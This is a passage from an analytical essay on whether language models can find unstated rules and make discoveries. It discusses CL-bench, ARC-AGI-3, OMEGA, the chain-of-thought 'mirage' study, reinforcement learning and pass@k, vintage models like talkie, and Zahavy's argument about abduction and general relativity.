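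GPT-5.1 had trouble with content as well as local rules. It met 73.4% of the rubrics about content and 76.7% of those about local rules. Local rules account for more of its failures mainly because more of the rubrics are about them.

Newer models have the same difficulty with everyday material. *CL-bench Life* (2026) is a companion test with 405 tasks about group chats, fitness logs and similar records. In October 2026, Qi, Hu and colleagues reported in *Ask Before You Answer* that Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna solved 14.6% of these tasks on average. In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with algebraic notation. When the user asked two turns later which moves would have been better, all four models answered in that notation.

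The four models met 81% of the rubrics whose wording mostly appeared in the final request, and 67% of the others. Shared words are a crude measure of whether a request mentions a requirement, but Qi and colleagues found the same pattern at every level of overlap. The average score rose to 21.0% when the models had to write out questions about the records before answering and check the answers afterwards.

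Trying again helps less. *CL-bench Life* reports that the chance of at least one fully correct answer rises with the number of attempts, but slowly after the eighth. A better model does help, at least on *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a similar test of whether AI agents follow long instructions, which also gives no partial credit. No model solved more than 25% of it when it came out in June, but Claude Fable 5 later reached 36.2%.

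In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on 4,179 synthetic examples in which the reasoning first extracts the relevant rules from the document and then uses them. The models' CL-bench scores rose, which suggests that some of the shortfall comes from how the models habitually reason.

### Is induction harder than application?

In three of CL-bench's four categories, the document supplies the knowledge, rules or procedures that the model has to apply. The fourth, empirical discovery and simulation, is supposed to require induction.

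| Category | Typical task | Tasks | Average length in tokens | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Judge a case in a fictional legal system | 663 | 8,300 | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | Analyse a game with new rules | 566 | 12,200 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Troubleshoot a product from its manual | 471 | 8,500 | 18.5% | 23.8% |
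| Empirical discovery and simulation | Find a pattern in experimental data | 199 | 16,700 | 11.7% | 18.1% |

Models scored about 6 points lower in the last category, and Dou and colleagues conclude that induction is harder for them than deduction. That may be true, but the results within each category are more complicated.

The last category covers experimental data, observational data and simulated environments. Finding a law in measurements should matter most on experimental data, where GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both better than their results on the test as a whole. Both did worse on observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved only 16.8%. Most models scored below 11% on simulated environments, but a simulation can be difficult because there is a lot to keep track of, even if the document states every rule.

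The other categories are just as uneven. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about legal and regulatory rules, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models solved less than 15% of the tasks about new mathematical systems. Both kinds of task require applying stated rules, yet the difference between them is more than twice the 6-point gap.

Length is another possible explanation. The documents in the last category are the longest on average, and scores fell in every category of model as the input grew. Even when a model succeeds on experimental data, it may not have inferred the rule from the data alone. One of the contexts concerns electrons spiralling through a magnetic field, and physics textbooks cover the relevant law. A model could recognise the situation and apply a law it already knows, which would be impossible with velite.

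*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test that includes images, is designed to separate the stages more carefully. It distinguishes finding evidence in a context, applying new information with familiar methods, and learning something new, such as the conclusion that a medical paper's results support. Of six models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B was the best at finding evidence and at learning something new, while Qwen3.5-Plus was the best at applying new information. Being better at application evidently doesn't guarantee being better at learning from evidence. But some of the "learning" tasks include stated rules, so the comparison isn't purely between application and induction.

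### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In CL-bench, a wrong answer might come from a failure to find the rule or a failure to use it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that gives the right answers has found the rule.

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, decades before Isaac Newton explained those shapes with a law of gravity:

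F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100 million weights to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very accurate, even for orbits it had not seen. But accurate predictions can't show whether a model has something like Newton's law or Kepler's ellipses, or a large collection of shortcuts.

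Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines how the model learns a new task:

1. Choose the facts that a model would track if it had found the underlying rule. For orbits, these are the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies.
2. Make a small dataset in which the correct answers depend only on those facts.
3. Train the model a little further on that dataset.
4. Look at its answers for cases outside the dataset.

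Many rules can fit a small dataset. The velite readings, for example, fit both the law and a cubic curve. The rule the model learns shows its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends towards when several fit the data. If its original training led it to represent masses, positions and velocities, it should generalise as though the answers depend on them.

The orbit model's new task was to predict the forces on the planets, and it did this badly. Vafa and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces. The search returned a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none looked anything like Newton's law. One would expect this if the model had learned a collection of shortcuts that work for particular orbits.

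The same study tested models trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. When further trained to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that still had the same legal moves as the real one. Their original training had rewarded only predicting moves, so it did not require them to distinguish between boards that allowed the same moves.

The orbit model predicted its data well without discovering the laws behind them. Though small and special-purpose, it is a counterexample to the general claim, made by some people, that a model must have discovered the laws behind its data if it predicts the data well enough. Good prediction is therefore not sufficient evidence of that discovery in a model of any size.

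The experiment can't show that large language models never find such laws. The orbit model saw only positions, with no text about physics, and it couldn't write out a hypothesis and check it. The probe also measures what a model tends towards after a little training, which may differ from what it can work out when asked for a law.

Vafa and colleagues tested three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models orbits and a few force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. The models did poorly. They had certainly seen Newton's law in training but failed to recognise it in an unlabelled table, which is a useful warning for anyone who gives raw data to a chatbot. But these models are now more than a year old, and one prompt format is a narrow test.

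### Finding rules by acting

A scientist who can't decide between two rules can take another measurement. One more velite reading, at 50 °C, would distinguish the law from the cubic curve. A model can't take new measurements in CL-bench, where the data are fixed, but doing so is central to the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

The test consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The model has to make moves, watch what changes on the screen, and work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. It then has to apply this on harder levels. The score is based on how many moves the model makes compared with how many people needed, so a model can score low by using too many moves as well as by failing to finish.

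In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all the games and that frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%.

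These results are much stronger than those from CL-bench, and they answer the question about unstated rules more directly. No document tells the model the rules, so it can't succeed by copying them or by following instructions carefully. The best current models can do induction when they are free to experiment. But someone designed these rules so that people could discover them quickly. A model that finds one recovers something somebody already knew, whereas a scientist studying a new alloy can't be sure that a simple rule exists.

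Astra's two scores came from the same model, so the gap of almost 30 points comes from the software around it. Such software can determine how the model receives each screen, how much it retains of its earlier moves, and whether it can take notes or run code. A score therefore measures a model and its setup together. Claude did better than Astra on the standard setup, but comparing Claude's 79% with Astra's 100% would reverse that ranking for reasons that have little to do with the models.

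The gap's implications for induction depend on what the adaptation supplied. If it only let Astra keep its notes from one move to the next, the lower score understated the model's ability to find rules. If it included hints about the kinds of rules that the games use, people had done part of the induction in advance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* guards against the second possibility by requiring submissions to be general-purpose and reproducible. Running the adapted setup on new games with different kinds of rules would be a more direct check, because better note-keeping should still help there, but hints about the old games shouldn't.

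## How far do models generalise when the training data is known?

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a model can find unstated rules, but not how far those rules are from its training data. If the model is commercial, nobody outside the company that trained it can check this. Researchers therefore do some of the training themselves, on a fixed set of tasks, and then test the model on tasks that differ in a stated way.

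Researchers who train a model from scratch know everything it learned from, but they can usually afford to train only a small one. Starting from an existing model gives them a more capable one, but they control only the training they add.

### OMEGA

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from existing models in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 templates that generate mathematics problems with answers, and used them to build matched training and test sets for three kinds of generalisation inspired by Boden's three kinds of creativity.

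| Kind | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a harder case | Count the rectangles inside a regular octagon whose sides lie along its sides or diagonals | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two skills together | Find the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961. Separately, solve −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0 | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
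| Transformative: a different method | Count the five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words one can make from n − 1 each of a, b and c |

In the exploratory example, every rectangle needs two parallel lines and two more at right angles to them. An octagon has four pairs of perpendicular directions. Two pairs give 11 rectangles each and two give 9 each, for a total of 40. The method is the same for the 12-sided polygon, but there is more to keep track of. It has six pairs, three giving 54 rectangles each and three giving 51 each, for a total of 315.

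In the compositional example, repeated division gives 329 as the greatest common divisor of the two whole numbers, and the cubic equation has roots 5, 3 and −4/9. The test problem requires factorising the two polynomials into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), then spotting their common factor, x² + 1.

The word problem in the training set is easy to split into cases. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, which makes 130. In the test problem the number of cases grows with n, so it is better to count all the words and subtract the impossible ones. An unlimited supply of letters would give 3ⁿ words. Only the three words that repeat one letter n times use too many of a letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

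For each setting, Sun and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 1,000 training problems. They used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion weights, and both showed the same patterns. For the exploratory tests, they trained the models on problems from the two lowest levels of difficulty. Dziri (2025), one of the researchers, gave the average exploratory gains in a summary also titled *OMEGA*.

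| Kind | Problems like those in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Up 38 points on average | Up 19 points on average |
| Compositional | Often above 69% correct after training | Usually up by less than 6 points |
| Transformative | Large gains, such as 56 points on finding the rank of a matrix | Often 0% correct |

Results vary widely around the averages. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and 83% at a harder one, while accuracy on the harder geometry problems rose by only 8 points. Accuracy on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems stayed at 3% even when training included every easier level.

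Sun and colleagues report that, on the compositional tests, training raised accuracy on one skill, rotating polygons, from 13% to 69%. Accuracy on problems that combined skills still improved little, except for a few closely related pairs that gained 7.5 to 15 points. On the transformative matrix problems, accuracy fell 30 points from 70%, apparently because training had made the model stick to a method that no longer worked well.

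Counting backwards is a textbook technique that was probably in Qwen's pre-training data, so the "new" method was new only relative to the 1,000 added problems. It also seems closer to what Boden called exploration, because it breaks no rule of mathematics. OMEGA gives good evidence that a short course of reinforcement learning on one method doesn't teach a small model when to abandon that method. It doesn't establish the limits of far larger models with broader training, such as those that solved open problems in 2026.

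### Two operations on four letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) controlled all of the training data. Their models learned two operations on strings of letters. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. In each example, the model had to apply two operations and write the intermediate string as a chain of thought. For instance, applying F1 and then F2 to HUSP gives UHFC and then HFCU.

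| What changed | Training | Test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 twice | F1 twice | 100% |
| Combination | F1 twice, and F1 and F2 in either order | F2 twice | 0.01% |
| Operation | F1 twice | F1 with F2, or F2 twice | 0% |
| Length | Four letters | Three or five letters | 0% |

When a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 to HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, since moving a letter 13 places twice returns it to where it started. When the task was F2 followed by F1, the model gave the right answer every time, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, but its intermediate string was wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought reproduce patterns from the training data, and that their apparent reasoning can be "a mirage".

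Some of these zeros prove very little. If every training example uses F1, neither a model nor a person could know what F2 does. The failure on the new combination is more informative, but every training example that began with F2 applied F1 next, so "after F2, apply F1" fits the training data as well as "apply the operations named". The model's correct intermediate strings and wrong answers are what the first rule would produce. The 0.01% also fits that rule, since 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, such as ANAN, give the same result under F1 and F2. The experiment therefore shows which rule the model favoured when two rules fit the training data.

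Mixing about 0.015% of unseen data into further training was generally enough for the model to handle new operations quickly. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens what is familiar to the model. The result could also mean that the model was already able to carry out the separate steps and needed a little evidence against its shortcut.

They also prove a limit on the expected error:

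test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible loss on one example, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the test combination never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2B, which is more than the loss can ever be. The theorem therefore allows both complete success and complete failure on new combinations, and the case for a mirage depends on the experiments.

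### When a prompt breaks one of the rules

A different experiment with small models trained from scratch had much better results. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial languages in which every string obeys two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The researchers then gave the network a beginning such as "bbaab", which breaks the rule about order and is therefore entirely outside the training distribution. The network can still obey the rule about numbers by adding one more a.

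The table shows how often a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, kept to the rule that was still possible.

| Rule that the network could still obey | Chance | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 15% | 66% | 38% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.3% | 19% | 7% |
| Correctly nested square brackets | 13% | 98% | 54% |
| An even number of a's, in a language where b's come first | 50% | 7% | 100% |

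The transformer scored only 16% on that rule with ordinary prompts, so its 7% isn't really a failure to generalise. Transformers are known to have trouble telling odd counts from even ones. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Mészáros and colleagues reported the highest accuracy reached during training.

Their explanation is that networks tend to learn simple rules. While learning the language of a's and b's, the transformer first learned the rule about order, which is easier, and then the rule about numbers. It had therefore learned something like two separate rules, and could still follow one when the other failed. The tendency to learn simple rules may also explain why its results were so different from those of Zhao and colleagues, whose training data allowed a simple shortcut. The test cases in both experiments could not have occurred in training, so we can't predict whether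 a model will fail on a case just from knowing that it is outside the training distribution.

### Do small models tell us about large ones?

Goedecke's *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* is the main reply to the mirage study. He objected that the study's model had only about 600,000 weights and had not been trained on human language. He sees reasoning as choosing between approaches and changing course ("wait, what if we tried"), and moving letters along the alphabet as just computation. He also pointed out that the study made no comparison with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields.

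A later version of the study partly addresses the point about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch and fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. On new combinations, LLaMA was fully correct 8.52% of the time and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two operations, both almost always failed at one or three. Adding 5% noise to the question format cut their scores from 100% to 32% and 10%.

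This shows that size alone doesn't prevent the failure. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples in one rigid format. That much repetition could teach any model that the format never changes. A fairer test of Qwen3-14B would be to explain F1 and F2 to it in plain English, without the fine-tuning. The results are a better guide to the effects of narrow training than to the abilities of a model trained on a broad range of text. They also give developers a good reason to vary their training data.

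### Does reinforcement learning create new strategies?

OMEGA is also relevant to a larger dispute among researchers about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new strategies or only makes it more likely to use those it already has. Both sides compare a model after reinforcement learning with the base model, which is the same model before that training.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, it is

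pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose p is 1% for the base model and 50% after training. With one attempt, the trained model looks much better, but with 256 attempts the base model has a 92% chance of success. If the gap between two models closes like this as k grows, the base model could already find the answers, just not reliably.

Several results follow this pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the gap between the base and trained models also narrows on factual questions as the number of attempts approaches 256. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had learned from examples to work both forwards and backwards, but it chose between the two at random and scored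 about 80%. Reinforcement learning brought it close to 100% by teaching it which strategy suits which kind of problem.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a base model's output has to change to reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from a difficult American school competition. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They replaced only about 4% of tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. Simply making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

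These changes are a small percentage of the tokens, but a typical solution had about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model made roughly 250 choices in each one. That is too much help to credit the base model alone with the solution. Zhang and colleagues also found that making the base model favour its own most likely solutions more strongly didn't reproduce the gain on these problems. The base model may already have most of the skill, but the trained model adds information about when to use it.

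Counting new outputs can mislead in the other direction. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 83.9% of a trained agent's sequences of search queries never appeared in the base model's attempts at the same problem. But the queries were quite predictable under the base model, whose uncertainty at each token was typically about that of a choice between two equally likely options. The paper concludes that training mainly shifted probability among existing strategies.

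The best evidence for new strategies comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew all the pre-training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer on single steps that expand or shorten strings of letters. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, and it received a reward only if its answer was correctly formatted and reached the target. On the harder problems, the usual step-by-step solution was too long for the token limit.

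At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on later problems. Pre-training had contained no such combined steps. Qwen3-4B showed a similar effect when trained to simplify logic circuits, and some of its shortcuts carried over to a type of problem that had never required them in training.

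Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Imitation would reinforce the shortcut because it appears in half of the successes, but reinforcement learning would discourage it because it appears in three quarters of the failures. In the experiment, imitation produced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning increasingly favoured valid ones.

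Training can give a model what is, for practical purposes, a new ability, even if sceptics are right that each shortcut only joins steps the base model already knew. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a literal sense training can only make texts more likely, but the increase can be very large. If a solution takes ten unusual choices, each with a 10% chance, the base model would find it about once in 10 billion attempts. Raising each chance to 90% brings the success rate to 35%.

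The two sides may also be studying different conditions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that training mostly improves selection on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. The length of training probably matters too. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy seemed to have levelled off at 30.0%, but another 2,000 training steps raised it to 40.8%.

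A difference in what training rewarded could explain why models learned to combine steps in the string experiment but mostly failed to combine skills in OMEGA. OMEGA's training problems never needed two skills at once, so training gave no incentive to combine them. In the string experiment, 40% of the training problems were too long to solve one step at a time, and combining steps was a way to earn the reward.

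## Could a model trained only on old texts make a later discovery?

Experiments with known training data usually use made-up problems, such as moving letters along the alphabet. A vintage model, a language model trained only on texts from before a chosen date, lets researchers use a real discovery instead. If the training data ends early enough, the model can't remember the answer. The best-known proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, a theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats his question.

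Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would cost much less than training one only on old texts, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

### The Einstein test

The fullest version of the Einstein test has five steps:

1. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough that the model's developers don't know about in advance.
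2. The committee collects what people knew before the breakthrough, and the model can train only on that.
3. The testers describe a problem that scientists of the time faced, without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter.
4. The model can ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results if scientists could have done those experiments at the time.
5. The model passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

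The cutoff date determines which part of a discovery the test covers. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. According to *Einstein and Hilbert*, he had all the physical consequences of general relativity by Christmas 1907, but needed eight more years and the help of mathematicians to find the theory's proper form.

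| Training data ends after | What the model could have read | What is left to discover |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Special relativity | The equivalence principle and everything that followed |
| 1911 | The equivalence principle | Gravity as curved spacetime, and its equations |
| 1913 | A draft theory by Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann | The right equations |
| 1930 | The complete theory | Nothing |

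A 1911 cutoff therefore leaves the happiest thought in the training data, at least for a model that reads German.

A model that passed with a clean cutoff would have reached a major result without recalling it from its training text. It still might not be able to do the same in today's physics, because the testers would have picked a problem they knew could be solved with the evidence of the time, and nobody knows whether today's open problems can be solved with today's evidence. A failure would show even less, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity.

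### What talkie can do

Levine and colleagues' model Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. General relativity was published within that period, so Talkie can't be used to test whether a model could discover the theory, but its makers suggest other targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis has 3.3 billion weights and a training cutoff of 1900, before both relativity and quantum theory.

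The first experiments with talkie measured simpler things than discovery. One took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how much each one surprised the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

An extra tenth of a bit of surprise per byte makes a 100-byte description about 1,000 times less likely. Surprise increased for events after 1930, most noticeably in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. It is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the events themselves, because a description that mentions a computer program could be improbable to talkie for its vocabulary alone. Assigning a high probability to a description of an event is also much easier than predicting the event, and inventing something is harder still.

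A test of programming in Python comes closer to invention, because talkie's training data predates digital computers. Levine and colleagues compared vintage models with modern ones of the same design trained on web pages, which include code. Each model was given a few example Python functions and 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

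In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but the model had 100 attempts and could easily have succeeded by luck. A model that copied the encoder and happened to write a minus sign 3% of the time would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ciphers of this kind are also ancient, so talkie's training data may well have included descriptions of them.

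Levine and colleagues' filter missed some later text, although they describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction". An earlier version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president in the 1930s, and the current one contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. If a filter missed only one token in a million, 260,000 tokens of later text would remain in talkie's training data. That is enough for two or three books, and a few sentences might be enough to invalidate a test of whether the model could discover general relativity.

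*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer doesn't rule one out, because a model may fail to recall something that was in its training data.

Apart from the difficulty of filtering, old text is scarce and much of it is in poor condition. The K2 Team's training data was 58 times as large as talkie's. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. Talkie was about as good as its twin at basic language and arithmetic but worse on average, even without the questions that would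 have made no sense in 1930.

Talkie is much weaker than a current model, even on its own period. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, talkie was the best model at judging which of several answers was likely. But on knowledge questions where the models had to write their own answers, its chat version scored 22.6 and Kimi K3 scored 94.4. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far less capable than the ones that solved open problems in 2026, so if a vintage model fails to make a discovery, the most likely reason is that the model is weak.

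### Hiding a discovery from a modern model

A different approach is to use a strong modern model and disguise the discovery. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues proposed turning landmark discoveries into puzzles that leave out the terms that would reveal the discovery, in *AInstein*. A later version, *AInstein* (2025), took its research problems from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and 20 AI researchers took part in the evaluation. The models' solutions were mostly conceptual, and nobody tested them by experiment. An expert can judge whether such a solution looks sensible, but often can't tell whether it would work.

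*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a disguise can matter. An open model with 20 billion weights had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Rival explanations | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and fit to data hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
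| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| Two invented cases | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All five cases | 87 | 48 | 53 |

The paper concludes that the model behaves as though it is recalling history rather than judging the explanations. But the model also did much better on the invented cases when the names were shown, and those cases have no history to recall. Names probably also help by indicating what the quantities are. The model may have recognised relativity, the most famous episode, from its structure alone, in which case the disguise failed. There were only 12 trials of each case in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

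In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha more heavily disguised a single discovery, Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses. He simulated 30 years of observations from a planet like Earth, tracking a sun, a planet like Mars and a fixed star. He removed the labels from the data and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" with a simple, almost geometrical explanation.

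The model found that one signal repeated every 2.1 time units, which was the length of the Martian year and the key to Kepler's analysis. It then found that a combination of two circles fitted the data fairly well. This is roughly Copernicus's picture of the planets, and the model got no further. After 67 minutes it described the data as a "breathing-orbit system". When Panchekha gave it the answer, it spent another 41 minutes checking and concluded that the data supported two ellipses, but it still couldn't work out exactly how they produced the numbers.

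Panchekha concludes that AI can't yet match the greatest human achievements. One run is weak evidence for that, and he admits that he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the numbers were directions on a sphere. Disguising the data kept the model from recalling the answer, but it also hid knowledge that Kepler used to find it, namely that he was looking at the sky.

### Hints and hindsight

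Even with a perfect cutoff, the testers know what was discovered later, and this can affect what they show the model. Suppose that physicists in 1906 knew 1,000 puzzling facts and that five of them point to general relativity. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five facts out of 1,000, so a tester who presents the right five has already solved much of the problem for the model. One of the five would be that all bodies fall at the same rate. Physicists had known this for centuries, and part of Einstein's achievement was seeing that it needed explaining.

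In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) consider posing the right question a critical gap in AI for physics. They give examples of AI finding new solutions and new equations, but put a question mark in place of an example for new mathematical frameworks, the category that includes general relativity.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) offers some evidence from astronomy. It compared ways of proposing research questions from the information available at a past date, and checked the proposals against what astronomers went on to study. Simply prompting a language model didn't reliably identify the questions they later studied, but a search program with no language model found some of them at every cutoff date. The study used one prompting strategy and one family of models, and the paper notes that it can't show that language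 models are unable to originate questions.

Hindsight also affects the grading. If a model writes 1,000 theories and one of them is right, a judge who knows general relativity can pick it out, but nobody could have done so in 1911. Such a judge may also be too generous with vague answers. "Gravity may be a form of motion" sounds like the equivalence principle to someone who already knows it. The Einstein test requires formal equivalence, which guards against vague answers but not against a lucky guess among many.

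### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models would fail the Einstein test no matter how strong they were. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. The suggestion that velite consists of loose grains, which heat presses together, helps illustrate them.

| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
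|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Heat lowers the resistance of loose-grained materials. Velite is loose-grained. | Heat lowers velite's resistance. |
| Induction | Ten materials are loose-grained, and heat lowers the resistance of each. | Heat lowers the resistance of loose-grained materials. |
| Abduction | Heat lowers the resistance of loose-grained materials. Surprisingly, it also lowers velite's resistance. | Perhaps velite is loose-grained. |

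Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction can also introduce a new rule to explain a surprising result, and this is what Zahavy means by a jump.

Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit shifted by an extra hundredth of a degree or so per century, and astronomers blamed a hidden planet. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) also argues that the data did not force the theory on anyone, since the phenomena most characteristic of it were still unknown in 1915. A program that only looked for patterns in the data would have found almost nothing to fix, so Zahavy rules out induction. He rules out deduction because it needs premises, which Einstein still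 had to find.

In Zahavy's account, Einstein made the remaining step, the abductive jump, by imagining a physical experience. He pictured a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall to the floor together, just as they would on Earth. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of this jump because they manipulate the words of physics without any such experience. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

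He also thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. This makes Hassabis's cutoff an awkward test of his argument, because a model trained on text up to 1911 could read the equivalence principle instead of having to invent it. A cutoff of 1906 would be a better test.

### From "not induction" to "incapable"

Zahavy makes a good case that general relativity didn't come from fitting data, but a much weaker case that this shows what a language model can't do.

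Zahavy's argument that there was no error to correct applies to training, but a trained model can propose an idea without changing its weights. If learning by prediction limited a model to induction, it would also prevent deduction, yet he accepts that models are rapidly mastering proofs.

Einstein also had a theoretical reason to look for a new theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy grants that an AI could plausibly find such a contradiction in the literature, but replies that finding an error is different from finding the fix. That is true, but a model could propose many fixes and check each for consistency. To rule this out, he would need to show that the right fix could never be among them.

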